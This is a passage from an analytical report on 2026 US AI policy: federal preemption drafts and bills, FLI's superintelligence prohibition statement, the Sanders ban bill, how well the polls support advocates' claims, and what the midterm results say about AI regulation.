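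The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning replaced by federal duties that state attorneys general could still enforce.

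Those duties went beyond SB 53. Large developers would have had to hire a licensed outside auditor to check their safety work twice a year and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. NetChoice generally supported the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The federal AI centre that would have licensed the auditors was due to lose its powers after three years.

Opponents argued that development and deployment could not be cleanly separated. In the letter published by Demand Progress, more than 130 groups gave the example of a state that bans chatbots from explaining how to build a biological weapon. A company would comply mainly by training its model to refuse, and training is part of development, so the company could claim that the federal law overrides the ban. The groups had already seen a similar argument in California, where critics of a children's chatbot bill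 said it would force developers to change how they trained their models. Even a weak claim could deter an attorney general with a small budget from suing.

The word "specifically" in the draft makes the broadest version of this fear less likely to come true. A court could decide that a general law against fraud or discrimination does not specifically regulate how companies develop models, even if a company has to retrain one to comply. But a ban aimed at AI would be harder to defend, and a state would not know whether its law was valid until a court ruled. In a separate letter, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states also warned that companies would use the clause in court.

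Supporters of AI safety rules disagreed about the draft's merits. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

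Kleinman appears to have published no view of the draft, and FLI did not sign the Demand Progress letter. His earlier statements suggest conflicting judgments of it. He praised SB 53 as an important start, and the draft would have demanded more of companies, so by that standard it had meaningful guardrails. But he also wants AI companies to face the same safeguards as makers of medicines and aircraft. The Demand Progress letter objects that the draft would not have kept a single dangerous product off the market, and by that standard it fell well short.

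### The position in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its first version would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas, however, are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That version expressly protected state rules on children, companies that deploy AI and the state's own purchases. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached a vote of the full House.

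Trahan changed course in November with a revised version that proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. Two other large bills appeared soon afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three would override stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would also let the federal government block dangerous models, a power that neither SB 53 nor the June draft included.

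The bills therefore offer states more than Kleinman asked for in his March statement, which left open the possibility of a federal law that displaced state laws. A federal floor would still cause disputes. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one, but it is less clear whether a state law that requires fewer reports while giving whistleblowers stronger rights is "more protective" overall. Someone would have to decide, and companies would have a reason to challenge the decision in court.

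None of the three bills has passed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's new version. The 60-vote requirement made preemption hard to pass, and it is also an obstacle to a strong federal law. Until Congress passes such a law, Kleinman's argument for leaving the states free to act still applies.

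## The Superintelligence Statement and the appeal to voters

State laws such as SB 53 regulate how companies build powerful AI. FLI also wants governments to forbid superintelligence, and on 22 October 2025 it published a 30-word statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The statement says the prohibition should not be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support.

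The signatories would agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, also signed, as did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's AI adviser, and Prince Harry and Meghan. According to *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), FLI included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's supporters.

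The statement launched with more than 1,000 names (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*), and members of the public could then add theirs online. The total reached nearly 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and passed 120,000 in just over a month, according to the institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*. The statement spread quickly, but these totals do not measure support among the general public because the signers chose to take part.

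FLI's 2023 letter had mainly asked companies to stop, but they ignored it. This time Tegmark wrote to the heads of the major American AI developers without expecting them to sign. He told O'Brien that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government "just steps in".

Kleinman's job is to persuade Washington to step in, but there is no public record of him promoting the statement in interviews, briefings or meetings with lawmakers. FLI's announcement quotes Tegmark and Aguirre. The newsletter that reported the 120,000 signatures quoted Kleinman, but on preemption. He may have raised the statement with lawmakers in private.

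### The two conditions

FLI did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, which scientists would count, or how many could dissent. Governments could set up a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research and reports where scientists agree. But climate scientists can measure the climate, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence, so an AI panel would have to reason from theory and from weaker systems, which might behave differently.

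The phrase "will be done safely" also applies to what the builders do. Even if researchers found a safe design, they would still have to believe that companies would use it.

The signatories do not all set the same safety standard. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by pursuing the wrong goals or through misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also signed, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that he would accept a very low but nonzero risk.

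Public buy-in is just as undefined, and could mean a majority in an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. FLI also left unclear whether one country's public could consent to a technology that would affect every other country. When FLI asked Americans who should determine the path of advanced AI, they put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second, according to its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

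Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. That description fits the first condition, which resembles the rule that a company must show a drug is safe before selling it, but it doesn't cover the second. Regulators do not ask whether the public wants a new drug, whereas under FLI's wording a superintelligence would remain illegal if the public did not want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. Because nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition, the prohibition would work as a ban for now.

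Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He was right that Congress could not enact it as written. A company needs to know before training a model whether the result would be illegal, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. But a more precise text would probably have lost signatures, since Bannon and Rice might not have agreed on which agency should enforce it.

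O'Brien raised a separate worry that AI companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do and that warnings about superintelligence may add to the hype. Tegmark agreed that much of AI was overhyped but said it had still advanced faster over four years than most people had predicted.

### The Sanders bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas published a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. Under FLI's statement, the prohibition could end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and most people wanted it. The bill would keep it illegal even then, until Congress repealed the law.

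The bill would also ban more than superintelligence as FLI defines it. FLI's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that was only as good as people at most office work could therefore be banned without being superintelligent in FLI's sense. The bill separately covers any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity".

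Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and companies would then need the agency's approval to deploy it. This part is closer to FLI's 2023 letter than to its 2025 statement. It is also clearer about who judges, at least for AI below the banned level, since the agency would decide with advice from a board of experts. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Because an American ban would not stop developers elsewhere, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls.

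Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". His view is closer to FLI's conditional position than to a permanent prohibition. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress then controlled by Republicans. Kleinman appears to have taken no public position on it.

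### What the polls measured

Kleinman often argues that voters of both parties want AI rules. In his TIME article, he wrote that more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats support robust regulation. The most likely source is FLI's own survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025, in which 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. FLI's published summary does not break that figure down by party. FLI's October newsletter reported that 70% of Republicans, and nearly 70% of all voters, thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, which is just short of the "more than 70%" Kleinman gave for both parties.

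Other surveys support the claim better. In Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats favoured requiring AI programs to pass tests before general use.

Kleinman has also said that 82% of Republicans want limits on AI. It is unclear which poll this comes from. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the same figure, but as the share of all voters in August 2023 who did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

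FLI's survey has weaknesses too. FLI wanted a prohibition, and it commissioned the questions and described "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking about it. The 64% who thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never exist, include both supporters of FLI's conditional prohibition and supporters of a permanent ban like the one in Sanders's bill. Tegmark went further and announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He subtracted the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible from 100%. But about 31% of respondents were in neither group, and not all of them necessarily opposed a race.

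FLI's claim about preemption also needs correcting. It wrote in its November newsletter that Americans "on both sides of the aisle" rejected preemption by three to one. The figure matches a poll that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, ran with the polling company YouGov that month. They asked American voters about "Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block states from regulating AI, which 57% opposed and 19% supported. Toscano and Bailey give the sample size as 1,000. An earlier Institute for Family Studies poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024 had a similar result on the ten-year moratorium, with 55% against, 18% in favour and 27% unsure.

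The three-to-one margin is for all voters. Among Trump supporters, the margin against the provision was less than two to one (43% to 25%), according to American Thinker's *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), an opinion piece from the institute. The wording may have increased opposition, because some people dislike adding unrelated measures to a defense bill. The institute was also campaigning against preemption.

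Most voters still opposed preemption in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Of 1,022 voters, 59% opposed the ten-year moratorium, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. But 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which does not campaign on AI, found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead. Voters can therefore oppose a ban on state laws and still welcome a strong national law, which is close to Kleinman's position.

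Polls from 2026 by organisations with no stake in AI policy confirm the general demand for rules. The same Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), also from May, only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted regulation, though some of them would be satisfied with "broad principles" for companies.

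Kleinman is right that majorities in both parties want rules, though the Republican majority is smaller in the Annenberg survey than his figures suggest. These answers are little guide to how people vote, since someone can call AI regulation urgent and still choose a candidate because of prices, immigration or party. In one January 2024 poll in Public Citizen's collection, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI, but real candidates also take positions on other issues.

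### The midterms

On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, Kleinman announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". Without naming a specific election, he said voters in "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley.

South Carolina's Senate race fits his account best. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light national AI rules that override state laws. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.) Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). She lost the strongly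 Republican state to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Technology money also did badly in other races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. However, about two-thirds of the super PACs' money came from the cryptocurrency industry. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Brown's victory is therefore weak evidence of voters' views on AI regulation.

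A simpler explanation for many of these results is that Democrats won almost everywhere. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including those in Kansas and Texas. In *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, Friedman (2026) read the result as a repudiation of Trump. Public First, a rival network that supports stronger AI safeguards, also spent money on Republicans, which allows a rough test of the two explanations. If voters had been rewarding candidates for their position on AI, the Republicans it backed should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

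The Senate race in Nebraska, which is as Republican as the states Kleinman had in mind, did not fit his account. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) describes an advertisement attacking Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, for supporting tax giveaways to Meta. The attack did not work, and Ricketts kept his seat after crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his independent challenger, Dan Osborn.

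Party primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party. Doug Fiefia's win in Utah supports Kleinman's argument, since Republican voters chose him after the White House opposed his AI bill. But Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores was the movement's best-known candidate, but his defeat was not a vote against AI rules, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race also complicates Kleinman's contrast between pro-human candidates and Silicon Valley money, because the AI company Anthropic is a major backer of Public First.

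Campaigns believed the issue would help them. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies and endorsed the same pro-human declaration as FLI. It counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats used advertisements about technology companies. It had found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new ones linked the companies to the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about AI itself. Observers disagree about how much AI mattered. In WNYC's *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms*, a technology reporter explained how AI became "a top issue for voters", whereas *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) describes it as "rarely the headline issue".

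The clearest evidence that voters acted on an AI-related issue comes from local ballot measures, where they could decide on data centers without choosing a party. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that they voted against data centers in 40 of 41 measures, across more than 30 localities in nine states. This strongly supports Kleinman's remark about "unwilling communities". It supports FLI's wider aims less strongly, since people can oppose a data center because of its electricity use, water use or noise and have no opinion about superintelligence.

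Kleinman's claim to speak for both parties may also become harder to maintain. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who argues that hostility to technology companies is moving from Republicans to Democrats and that Trump's resistance to AI rules has reinforced the shift. Some Republicans still work with FLI, including Governor Ron DeSantis, who in March 2026 told Florida's agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI. But if AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, Kleinman will find it harder to win the Republican votes that most bills will still need in the Senate.
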